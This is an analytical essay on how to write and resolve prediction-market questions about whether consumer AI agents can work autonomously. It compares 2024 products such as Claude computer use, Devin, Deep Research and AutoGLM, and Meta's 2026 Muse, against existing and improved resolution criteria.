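An incidental condition had decided the answer. To keep the user from helping, the creator could have typed one instruction and then left the keyboard alone. An author can catch such conditions by deleting each condition in turn and checking whether the title still describes the test. This test would still have been about GUIs without the voice commands, but not without the clicking. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* has a rule for this: "If a complicating detail does not make a question more insightful, remove it."

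However, the creator probably blamed the voice requirement too much. In a companion question, Manifold's *What GUI tasks will Claude be able to do automatically*, the same person gave the demo five tries at each task and required at least four successes.

| Task | Result | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Exit the text editor Vim | YES | It did this very easily |
| See which browser tabs are open | YES | It did this very easily, after the creator limited the tabs to five to fit the demo's small screen |
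| Send an email | YES | It put the title in the recipient field but usually corrected itself, and succeeded four times |
| Resolve a Manifold question | NO | It hit rate limits before it could log in |
| Find the companion question and download its banner image | NO | It hit rate limits |
| Transfer money between bank accounts | NO | It refused |
| Drag a file to another folder | NO | It couldn't drag |

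The demo couldn't get as far as logging in, so a voice interface alone would not have produced a YES. A higher rate limit might have changed two of the four failures, and neither shows that Claude couldn't operate a GUI, although the failed drag does. The refusal to transfer money matters to a consumer but isn't evidence about skill. The short notes on each task are therefore more informative than the list of YES and NO results.

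### Six to twelve hours of set-up

Manifold's *Will I automate Vanguard rebalancing with an AI agent by 2026?* allows much more preparation. Twice a year, its creator rebalances a Vanguard retirement account, returning five index funds to fixed shares of the total. The question resolves YES if an AI agent does this at least once by December 31, 2026. The creator is not a professional programmer but has used AI to build a calculator app and a program that collects data from websites.

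The creator promises to spend 6 to 12 hours on set-up and experiments. During the run, the agent must log in with a saved password, read the current holdings, propose trades and place them. Under the criteria, the user may enter a two-factor authentication code, approve the plan and approve each trade, but may not navigate or enter any other data. With five funds, the user may therefore intervene up to seven times. In May 2026, traders gave the question a 34% chance.

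| | 2024 consumer-grade question | GUI question | Vanguard question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up | Creator can verify autonomy "within the first few minutes of use" | No time limit, but no custom code | 6 to 12 hours, scripts allowed |
| Help during the run | Not mentioned | Voice commands | Security code and approvals |
| Who may demonstrate it | Creator's own check is enough | Creator or another Manifold user | Creator |
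| Promised record | None | None | Write-up or screen recording after a YES |

A check in the first few minutes mostly tests the product. After 12 hours of experiments, the result also depends on the tester's skill and patience, so a YES on the Vanguard question would show what a determined amateur can build but would be weak evidence that the product is consumer-grade. The 6-hour minimum is still a good idea, and the other two questions lack one. Without a minimum, a NO could mean that the tester gave up after ten minutes.

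The Vanguard criteria leave open what the AI has to do. One commenter, who assumed the finished tool would include an agent, asked why it needed one when simple arithmetic and a script that operates web pages could do the job. The creator replied that an amateur would need AI to design and debug the automation within 12 hours. The criteria require "the AI agent" to log in and place the trades, but the reply suggests that a fixed script written with AI might satisfy the creator. Writing a script with AI is a different achievement from having an agent place the trades, and the creator of the Manifold question is the only judge. The promise of a recording applies only to a YES, although a recording of a failed attempt would be just as useful for learning what went wrong.

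### Judges without access

Resolvers can't always get the product they have to judge. The blogger Scott Alexander faced this problem in a bet about image generators, described in Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. In June 2022 he bet a reader $100 that by June 2025 an AI could draw at least three of five odd scenes correctly in every detail. One scene was a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail. The AI would get ten tries at each scene, and the writer Gwern would settle any disagreement.

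Alexander claimed victory that September in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. The public couldn't use Google's Imagen, and he had needed three months to persuade someone at Google to run his prompts. Imagen also refused to draw people, so he changed the people to robots. He excused a doubtful robot farmer because the original bet had not asked for a robot. By his count, Imagen had drawn three scenes correctly.

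Readers objected, and evaluators at the data-labelling company Surge AI looked at the same pictures and accepted only one scene. They found no bell on any llama's tail, and most of the basketballs that should have been red weren't. Alexander withdrew his claim. In January 2024 the evaluators accepted two of the five scenes from a newer model, which angered traders who had bet on a win. Later that year Alexander couldn't reach the head of Surge AI for another ruling. The bet ended in June 2025, when ChatGPT drew all five scenes and Gwern agreed that Alexander had won.

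Fixing the prompts in 2022 made it possible to compare models released years apart, but people still disagreed about the pictures. Anyone planning a similar test of agents needs a named judge and a substitute, and should decide beforehand what happens if the product refuses the task as written.

### Creators who trade on their own questions

Manifold's *FAQ* tells market creators they may use their own judgment, and suggests that people bet YES on their personal goals to motivate themselves. James Grugett, one of Manifold's founders, recalls that almost everyone thought it was crazy to let people create a market, trade in it and resolve it themselves. He credits much of the site's success to letting anyone ask anything.

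Traders have limited protection against a biased market creator. Under Manifold's rules for moderators, a resolution stands if it can be defended, "even if poorly". A creator who profits from an ambiguous resolution gets a warning the first time, unless the fraud is obvious. *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that vague questions lead traders to study the resolver's opinions instead of the world. Outsiders can then learn little about the event from the price.

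Manifold's *Guidance for running a market* sets a stricter standard for questions whose answer only the creator or close friends can know. These questions count towards the site's rankings only if the creator doesn't trade, gives friends no inside advantage, and specifies concrete evidence at the start. The same standard would suit any hands-on test. The creator of the companion question about Claude didn't trade on it for a similar reason.

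On Metaculus, only the site's administrators can resolve public questions, although they may appoint a Resolution Council of named people for the most important ones. This rule removes the conflict of interest but makes hands-on tests hard to run. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* rule out most questions that would take administrators more than about 15 minutes to resolve, and twenty agent jobs would take far longer. A practical solution is to have an outside tester run the jobs and publish a record that an administrator can check in 15 minutes.

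### Late rules, outside evidence and void questions

Clarifications are common enough that traders should expect them. In *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, Nechepurenko (2026) found 1,549 official clarifications across 185,550 Polymarket questions, or about one for every 120. Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a contract. Its administrators are most willing to clarify an open question when it is new, its criteria conflict, or the added detail doesn't substantially change the meaning.

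By that standard, the GUI question's creator was right to accept demonstrations from other users, because the creator might not have had access. The ban on custom code is harder to defend because it came after the deadline and excluded a candidate. It was a sensible reading of a question about what AI could do, and a trader who had bet YES accepted the result. But somebody could have spent December building a voice interface without knowing it wouldn't count.

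Traders will probably see only the successful outside demonstrations, so a demonstrator should publish the whole unedited run and report how many attempts came before it.

When the evidence doesn't support YES or NO, Metaculus resolves a question as "Ambiguous" if nobody can establish what happened, as when two testers report opposite results and neither kept a record. It resolves the question as "Annulled" if the facts are clear but the question doesn't fit them, as when a company withdraws the plan named in the criteria. On Manifold, only moderators can void a question, which returns traders' stakes and takes back any profit from shares they had already sold.

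Creators can also resolve a question partially. Manifold's *Will AI be able to generate an interactive web front-end* resolved at 25%. Manifold's *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* recommends partial resolution over voiding a question when the event partly happened. Partial resolution is fairer still if the creator publishes the formula in advance. For example, a question could resolve at 75% if the agent completes 15 of 20 jobs.

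An author can settle most of these matters in one paragraph:

> On January 10, 2028, a named tester with no position in this question will run the test from a new account in the United States, on the plan and settings listed above. Set-up may take up to 30 minutes and must not involve writing code. The tester will draw the job from a list written before trading opened, and will publish an unedited recording with the verdict. If the tester cannot get the product, a named substitute will try within 14 days. If the substitute cannot get it either, the question resolves NO. Clarifications must not add conditions.

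If neither tester can get the product, resolving NO makes sense for a question about consumers, but voiding the market would be better for a question about capability.

### How often questions go wrong

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 8% of Metaculus questions have ended without a usable answer. The team built a system in which some AI agents write questions and others reject any that seem ambiguous or hard to resolve. Based on three bad questions in a sample of 100, they estimate that about 4% of the system's questions need to be annulled. The confidence interval runs from 1.1% to 8.4%, so the system may be no better than Metaculus.

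All three failures occurred because the data were unavailable. A government shutdown had interrupted one source, and the other two never published the figures that the questions relied on. A question about an agent can fail in the same way if it depends on a company to publish a success rate.

Formal disputes are rarer. Nechepurenko counted 1,604 on Polymarket against 159,447 proposed answers, or about 1%. But challengers typically have to put up $750, which discourages people from disputing small markets. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, examined 3,323 disputes that went to a vote. Voters decided that it was too early to answer in 54% of them and that the answer was unknown in only 2%, so most were about timing. Hands-on questions probably cause more trouble than these rates suggest, because the resolver has to produce the evidence as well as interpret it.

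A question's wording alone is a weak predictor of whether it will cause a dispute. In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) gave four language models the rules of 549 disputed Polymarket questions and 549 undisputed ones. The best model classified 57% correctly, while guessing would get 50%. The researchers concluded that clear wording is not decisive and that most disputes come from events and conflicting reports.

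That conclusion goes too far, because the models may have been bad at spotting weak rules. Better wording would have helped in at least two cases. Wen and colleagues themselves describe a market with more than $200 million in trading that depended on whether the jacket and trousers worn by Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, were a "suit". *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) excludes a question on the exchange Kalshi about the "top-ranked" AI model because the question's rules didn't name a ranking.

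More precise wording can also make a question miss what it was meant to cover. A commenter on the LessWrong post describes a Kalshi market on student debt forgiveness that counted only forgiveness by law or executive order. The government announced debt relief by another route, and traders who had correctly predicted forgiveness lost money.

The GUI question had the same weakness. Metaculus' guidelines recommend the forecaster Philip Tetlock's "clairvoyance test", which asks whether someone who could see the future could say with certainty how a question would resolve. The GUI question passes this test, apart from the late rule about custom code. A clairvoyant could have watched the blindfolded creator fail to resolve the market and answered NO, without learning whether AI could operate a GUI.

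A rehearsal would help an author find this kind of mistake before trading starts. One person plays the agent, another follows the user's rules, and they list every ability the agent needs. A rehearsal of the GUI test in January 2024 would have shown that the agent needed to understand speech as well as click the right button.

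## Applying the definition to the products of late 2024

Manifold's question resolved NO without an explanation, so outsiders can check only the verdict, not the reasoning. A YES required just one product that met the conditions on maker and access and passed either autonomy test by December 31, 2024. A NO means that no product on the market did, so a fair check starts with a list of candidates. The check also has to exclude Alexa's voice ordering, because counting it would have made the answer YES before anyone traded.

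### What companies offered at the deadline

Anthropic released computer use on October 22, 2024 as a public beta for developers. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) calls the feature experimental and "at times cumbersome and error-prone", and lists scrolling, dragging and zooming as actions Claude had trouble with. In *Initial explorations of Anthropic’s new Computer Use capability*, Willison (2024) describes starting it the same day with an API key and one command, since he already had Docker on his Mac. Claude then found his website, searched it for pelicans, and compiled and ran two short programs, but failed to solve a Sudoku.

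Willison's experience makes the access test less clear-cut than the label "developer beta" suggests. The Manifold creator would have accepted any system they could use and verify within a few minutes, which a programmer with Docker could do but most consumers could not. The question also excluded open-source demos, and the quickest way to start was a demo on GitHub, so computer use probably fails on both counts.

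Google announced two candidates on December 11. One was Project Mariner, a research prototype that ran as an experimental Chrome extension. According to Google's post *Introducing Gemini 2.0*, Mariner could type, scroll and click only in the active tab, and it asked for confirmation before a purchase. It scored 83.5% on WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on real websites, but was slow and not always accurate. It failed the access test because only "trusted testers" could use it.

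The other was Deep Research, a feature that searches the web and writes a report. *Try Deep Research and our new experimental model in Gemini* (Citron, 2024) announced it for subscribers to Gemini Advanced, which cost about $20 a month. Subscribers selected it from a menu and typed a question. It started in English only, but by December 20 it worked in more than 45 languages and 150 countries, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini Advanced rolls out ‘Deep Research’ as first agentic feature*.

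Devin, the coding agent, had become generally available the day before for engineering teams, starting at $500 a month. Cognition's *Devin is now generally available* (2024) advises customers to keep sessions under about three hours and to assign tasks "that you know how to do yourself". That advice excludes most consumers more firmly than the price does, because the Manifold question set no price limit. Three hours is a recommended maximum for a session, not a measurement of how long Devin can work unattended, and Cognition acknowledges that Devin "often needs guidance". In one of its examples, Devin planned a feature with the user, changed several files and wrote tests, but a person had to resolve a conflict with other changes to the code. Even so, Devin comes closest to the question creator's picture of an AI that designs and redesigns a program for 30 minutes.

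The easiest candidate to overlook is AutoGLM, an agent from the Chinese lab Zhipu AI that operated web browsers and Android phones. The phone version was open only to invited users and asked for confirmation before making a payment. The Star's *China’s Zhipu AI says its app can operate your smartphone for you* (2024) reports that in a newspaper's test, the agent sent WeChat messages to the wrong person and booked a hotel room for 30 days instead of two.

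The browser version was easier to get. *AutoGLM* (Liu, Qin et al., 2024) reports that "select" web capabilities were publicly available through a plug-in in the Chrome and Edge stores, but doesn't list which ones. The paper also demonstrates AutoGLM booking a table on OpenTable. If the plug-in could do that in a browser where the user was signed in, it arguably passed the control test. The AI Agent Index's *AutoGLM* entry dates the first release to October 28, 2024 and lists the product as free, although the Index team didn't check the price until December 2025.

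OpenAI released Operator on January 23, 2025, too late to count as a 2024 product. OpenAI had trained it to hand control to the user for logins and payment details, and to ask for approval before it submitted an order or sent an email. It declined bank transfers. On email and financial sites, the user had to supervise it closely. On the scale of control described earlier, Operator acted on approval for most purchases but left the user to enter the card number.

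| Product | Established maker? | Consumer access? | Extended work? | Control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude computer use | Yes: the question names Anthropic | No: an API key and Docker | Unclear: some customers' tasks took hundreds of steps, but Anthropic gave no times | Yes: pointer, keyboard and programs |
| Project Mariner | Yes: Google is a FAANG company | No: trusted testers only | Unclear: Google gave no times | Yes: one browser tab |
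| Gemini Deep Research | Yes: Google again | Yes: any Gemini Advanced subscriber | Disputed: a few minutes | No: it only reads web pages |
| Devin | Probably: a young company, but not a side project | Probably not: for engineering teams | Probably: sessions of up to about three hours | Probably: it proposes changes to the customer's code on GitHub |
| AutoGLM plug-in | Probably: a lab with its own models | Probably: in two public stores | Unclear: no times | Unclear: only "select" capabilities |
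| Operator | Yes: the question names OpenAI | No: not out until January 23, 2025 | Unclear: no times | Yes: with the user's approval |

### Is a few minutes "notable"?

Deep Research is the hardest case because it clearly passes every condition except the one on time. It first writes a research plan, which the user can revise or approve. It then spends "a few minutes" searching, and Citron explains that it starts new searches based on what it has learned. Google's *Gemini Deep Research*, a later page on how the company built the first version, adds that the system looks for missing information and discrepancies at each step. A planner divides the question into smaller tasks for other models, so the system resembles the creator's AI that "talks to itself". Unlike o1 without tools, it also gets new information between steps.

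The wording of the question offers considerable support for YES. Its explanation of the extended-work test mentions "a non-trivial amount of time", which is a lower bar than "a notable amount of time", and 30 minutes appears only in an example. The creator didn't mention time at all in a later Manifold comment about personal assistants. The access test also supports YES, because Deep Research could finish a whole job in roughly the few minutes the creator allowed for verifying a product's autonomy.

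On the other side, if a few minutes is enough, the time condition excludes little more than chatbots that answer at once. The only number in the criteria is 30 minutes, and a five-minute run is a sixth of that. A trader betting NO could add that the user approves the plan first, and that Google says the work happens "under your supervision".

The point about supervision is weak, because the approval comes before the research starts and the user does nothing after that. The 30-minute figure is a better argument. People usually choose examples of roughly the size they have in mind, so someone who gives 30 minutes as an example is probably not thinking of five. NO is therefore the slightly better reading, but the creator could have defended YES with direct quotations from the question, so a bet on Deep Research depended on how the creator would interpret an adjective.

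### The readings that change the answer

Each row of this table accepts one disputed reading and decides all the others against YES.

| Reading | Product that would qualify | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| A few minutes is a "notable" time | Deep Research | Nothing |
| Running a Docker command is not "retooling" | Computer use | The exclusion of GitHub demos doesn't apply to an established lab |
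| A trusted tester is an ordinary consumer | Project Mariner | Nothing |
| A $500 subscription for engineers is "consumer-grade" | Devin | Cognition is "established" |
| Booking a table in the user's browser is "control" | AutoGLM plug-in | The plug-in could make bookings, and Zhipu is "established" |

The access test excludes more products than any other test, but few people would seriously argue that Mariner's invited testers were ordinary consumers or that Devin was a consumer product. Deep Research passes the access test because anyone could subscribe to it, so the NO resolution depends on the phrase "over a notable amount of time". If a few minutes is long enough, the question resolves YES regardless of the other products.

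AutoGLM raises a different problem. The creator was willing to count Inflection and Adept as established, so it would be hard to reject Zhipu. But it remains uncertain what the AutoGLM plug-in could do. In December 2024, someone could have found out by installing it and asking it to book a table. Two years later, this is much harder because the product has changed. A careful resolver who reached NO on Deep Research would still have had to check this.

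With the same criteria but a deadline of January 31, 2025, the question would probably have resolved YES because of Operator. Operator's price and its restriction to the United States wouldn't have disqualified it, because the question set no conditions on price or country.

### Improved criteria

*How Smart Is Your GUI Agent? (2026)* observes that researchers still lack a shared vocabulary for how autonomous a screen-operating agent is. We can write a question that doesn't depend on such a vocabulary by reporting separate answers. The version of the question below combines the criteria from the earlier sections and changes them where the 2024 products exposed a problem.

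> The question resolves YES if one product gets YES on access, extended work and control. Traders may nominate products until 14 days before the test date. A named tester with no position in the question answers the three parts separately for each product, using the same plan and settings throughout. The tester publishes a recording of every attempt. Access is YES if any adult in the United States can get the product on the test date without an invitation, for no more than $30 a month including the use the test requires, and at least eight of ten people who do not program can set it up within 30 minutes. Extended work is YES if the product completes at least eight of ten jobs that would each take a skilled person new to the job at least two hours and that each contain an obstacle that forces a change of plan. The user may approve or correct the plan once, before the work starts, and then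 does nothing until the product finishes. Control is YES if the product completes at least eight of ten jobs that change something on the user's computer or in an online account. The product must choose and perform the steps without a function that its maker built for that particular job. The user may sign in and approve changes that are hard to undo, but performs no other step. The tester draws all jobs from a list written before trading opened. A job counts as complete only if the result meets every requirement and the product caused no harmful side effects. An answer is UNKNOWN if neither the tester nor a named substitute can run the jobs.

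| Original wording | Change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Established tech firm" | Any maker | The word says little about whether consumers can get Devin or AutoGLM |
| No "significant challenge, need of luck, or retooling" | Limits on price, country and set-up | One command was easy for Willison but would stop most people |
| "A notable amount of time" | Two hours of a skilled person's work | Five minutes of fast work may replace hours of slow work |
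| "Plan and iterate" | An obstacle in every job | A plan on the screen doesn't prove that the product can change it |
| No rule on early approval | One approval or correction before the work starts | Deep Research shows its plan first, and a careful human assistant might too |
| "Directly control" | Jobs without a purpose-built function | A fixed ordering command, like Alexa's, shouldn't pass |
| No success rate | Eight jobs out of ten | One lucky run shouldn't settle the question |
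| Either kind of autonomy | Three answers, all of which must be YES | A reader can see which test a product failed |
| No list of candidates | Nominations by traders | A resolver can easily miss a browser plug-in |

Using ten jobs of each kind is a compromise between accuracy and cost. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a 93% chance of completing at least eight of ten, but one that succeeds 70% of the time also has a 38% chance, compared with 24% on the earlier test of 20 jobs. Timing 20 jobs would cost more, however. If three people do each two-hour job to establish how long it takes, even ten jobs need at least 60 hours of skilled work. An author who can't pay for that could use tasks with published human times, provided that the solutions weren't in the training data of the products' models.

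A reader who prefers the original "either" rule to three YES answers can apply it to the published results without running another test.

### The 2024 products again

Nobody ran these jobs in 2024, so the table relies on what the companies and outside testers published. "Untested" means the evidence doesn't favour either answer.

| Product | Access | Extended work | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude computer use | NO | Probably NO | NO |
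| Project Mariner | NO | Untested | Untested |
| Gemini Deep Research | YES | Untested | NO |
| Devin | NO | Probably NO | Probably NO |
| AutoGLM plug-in | Untested | Untested | Probably NO |
| Operator, in January 2025 | NO | Untested | Probably NO |

The success-rate requirement changes the result for Anthropic's computer use. Under the original wording, it passed the control test because it could use the pointer. But Anthropic reported that it completed 14.9% of OSWorld's short tasks, or 22.0% when allowed more steps. An agent that succeeds 22% of the time has about one chance in 6,000 of completing at least eight jobs out of ten.

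AutoGLM's results depend heavily on which jobs the tester chooses. It completed 96.2% of 200 requests on OpenTable, but all of them were restaurant bookings, and Zhipu had trained it for that environment. On VAB-WebArena-Lite, a more varied set of 165 web tasks, it completed 55.2%, a rate that would give it about a 10% chance of passing. The tester should therefore draw jobs from several kinds of website, or a product that is excellent at one errand could pass as a general assistant.

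Mariner's separate answers preserve information that a single NO would lose. If it had the same success rate on the control jobs as on WebVoyager, it would have about a 78% chance of completing at least eight of ten. That estimate is probably too high, because finding a page is easier than changing an order. Still, the table doesn't rule out that an agent good enough to pass existed in December 2024 but wasn't available to consumers.

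Deep Research does better when the test counts human time instead of clock time, but it is hard to tell how much better. Citron promises to save users "hours". According to a footnote, Google compared the time Deep Research takes to generate a report with an estimate of how long a person would need to read everything it browses. But a person wouldn't read everything. If the tool opened 100 pages that each took three minutes to read, reading them all would take five hours. A researcher who read only the ten best and spent an hour writing would finish in 90 minutes, which is below the two-hour limit. To find out how long the work takes a person, someone would have to time people on the same assignment.

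Devin would probably fail the extended-work test despite its long sessions. METR later estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a stronger model released after the deadline, had a 50% time horizon of about one hour, meaning it succeeds on about half of programming tasks that take a person that long. An agent with that success rate is unlikely to complete eight of ten tasks that take two hours or more.

Devin also shows how much a price limit can matter. In April 2025, Cognition cut the entry price from $500 a month to $20, according to VentureBeat's *Devin 2.0 is here*. The new entry price would have met a $30 limit, but customers paid $2.25 for each unit of computing, so $20 bought about nine units. A job that needed 20 units would have cost $45. Even at the lower price, people who don't program would still have had to set it up.

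No product in the table comes close to three YES answers, so the question would have resolved NO even if Deep Research had passed the extended-work test. This NO is much firmer than the original one because it doesn't depend on what "notable" means.

### Muse in December 2026

Muse is a useful comparison because Meta made it for ordinary consumers from the start. *Introducing Muse* (Meta, September 8, 2026) describes it as a personal agent "built for everyone". *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* (Constantin, 2026) reports that each user gets a separate virtual machine for Muse to work on.

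Under the 2024 wording, Muse would almost certainly cause the question to resolve YES. Meta is a FAANG company, millions of people have set up accounts, and Muse can buy things online for its user. The result is less certain under the improved criteria.

| Test | Answer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Access | YES | Free, with more than 10 million accounts in the United States and Canada by October 21 |
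| Extended work | Untested | Muse keeps working after the user closes the app, but that doesn't show how hard a job it can finish |
| Control | Probably YES | It buys and books for the user, with approval |

GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) describes a shopper who asks Muse to find a gift, then closes the app while it continues comparing options. Muse must get the user's approval for each purchase at checkout, even if the user has connected the shop and saved a payment method. The control test allows these approvals. A tester would still have to choose jobs that go beyond Muse's built-in shopping functions, such as changing the delivery address on one order without affecting another. Muse could plausibly do this with its virtual machine, but a tester would need to try it ten times to find out.

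Comparing gifts may take a person only 20 minutes, so it wouldn't be enough for the extended-work test even if Muse ran all afternoon. A better job would be to plan a week's holiday for six people with different budgets and dates, where one hotel turns out to be full. The job should end when Muse delivers a complete plan with prices, before it books anything. Otherwise Muse would fail the extended-work test because it must get approval at checkout, a rule that the control test allows.
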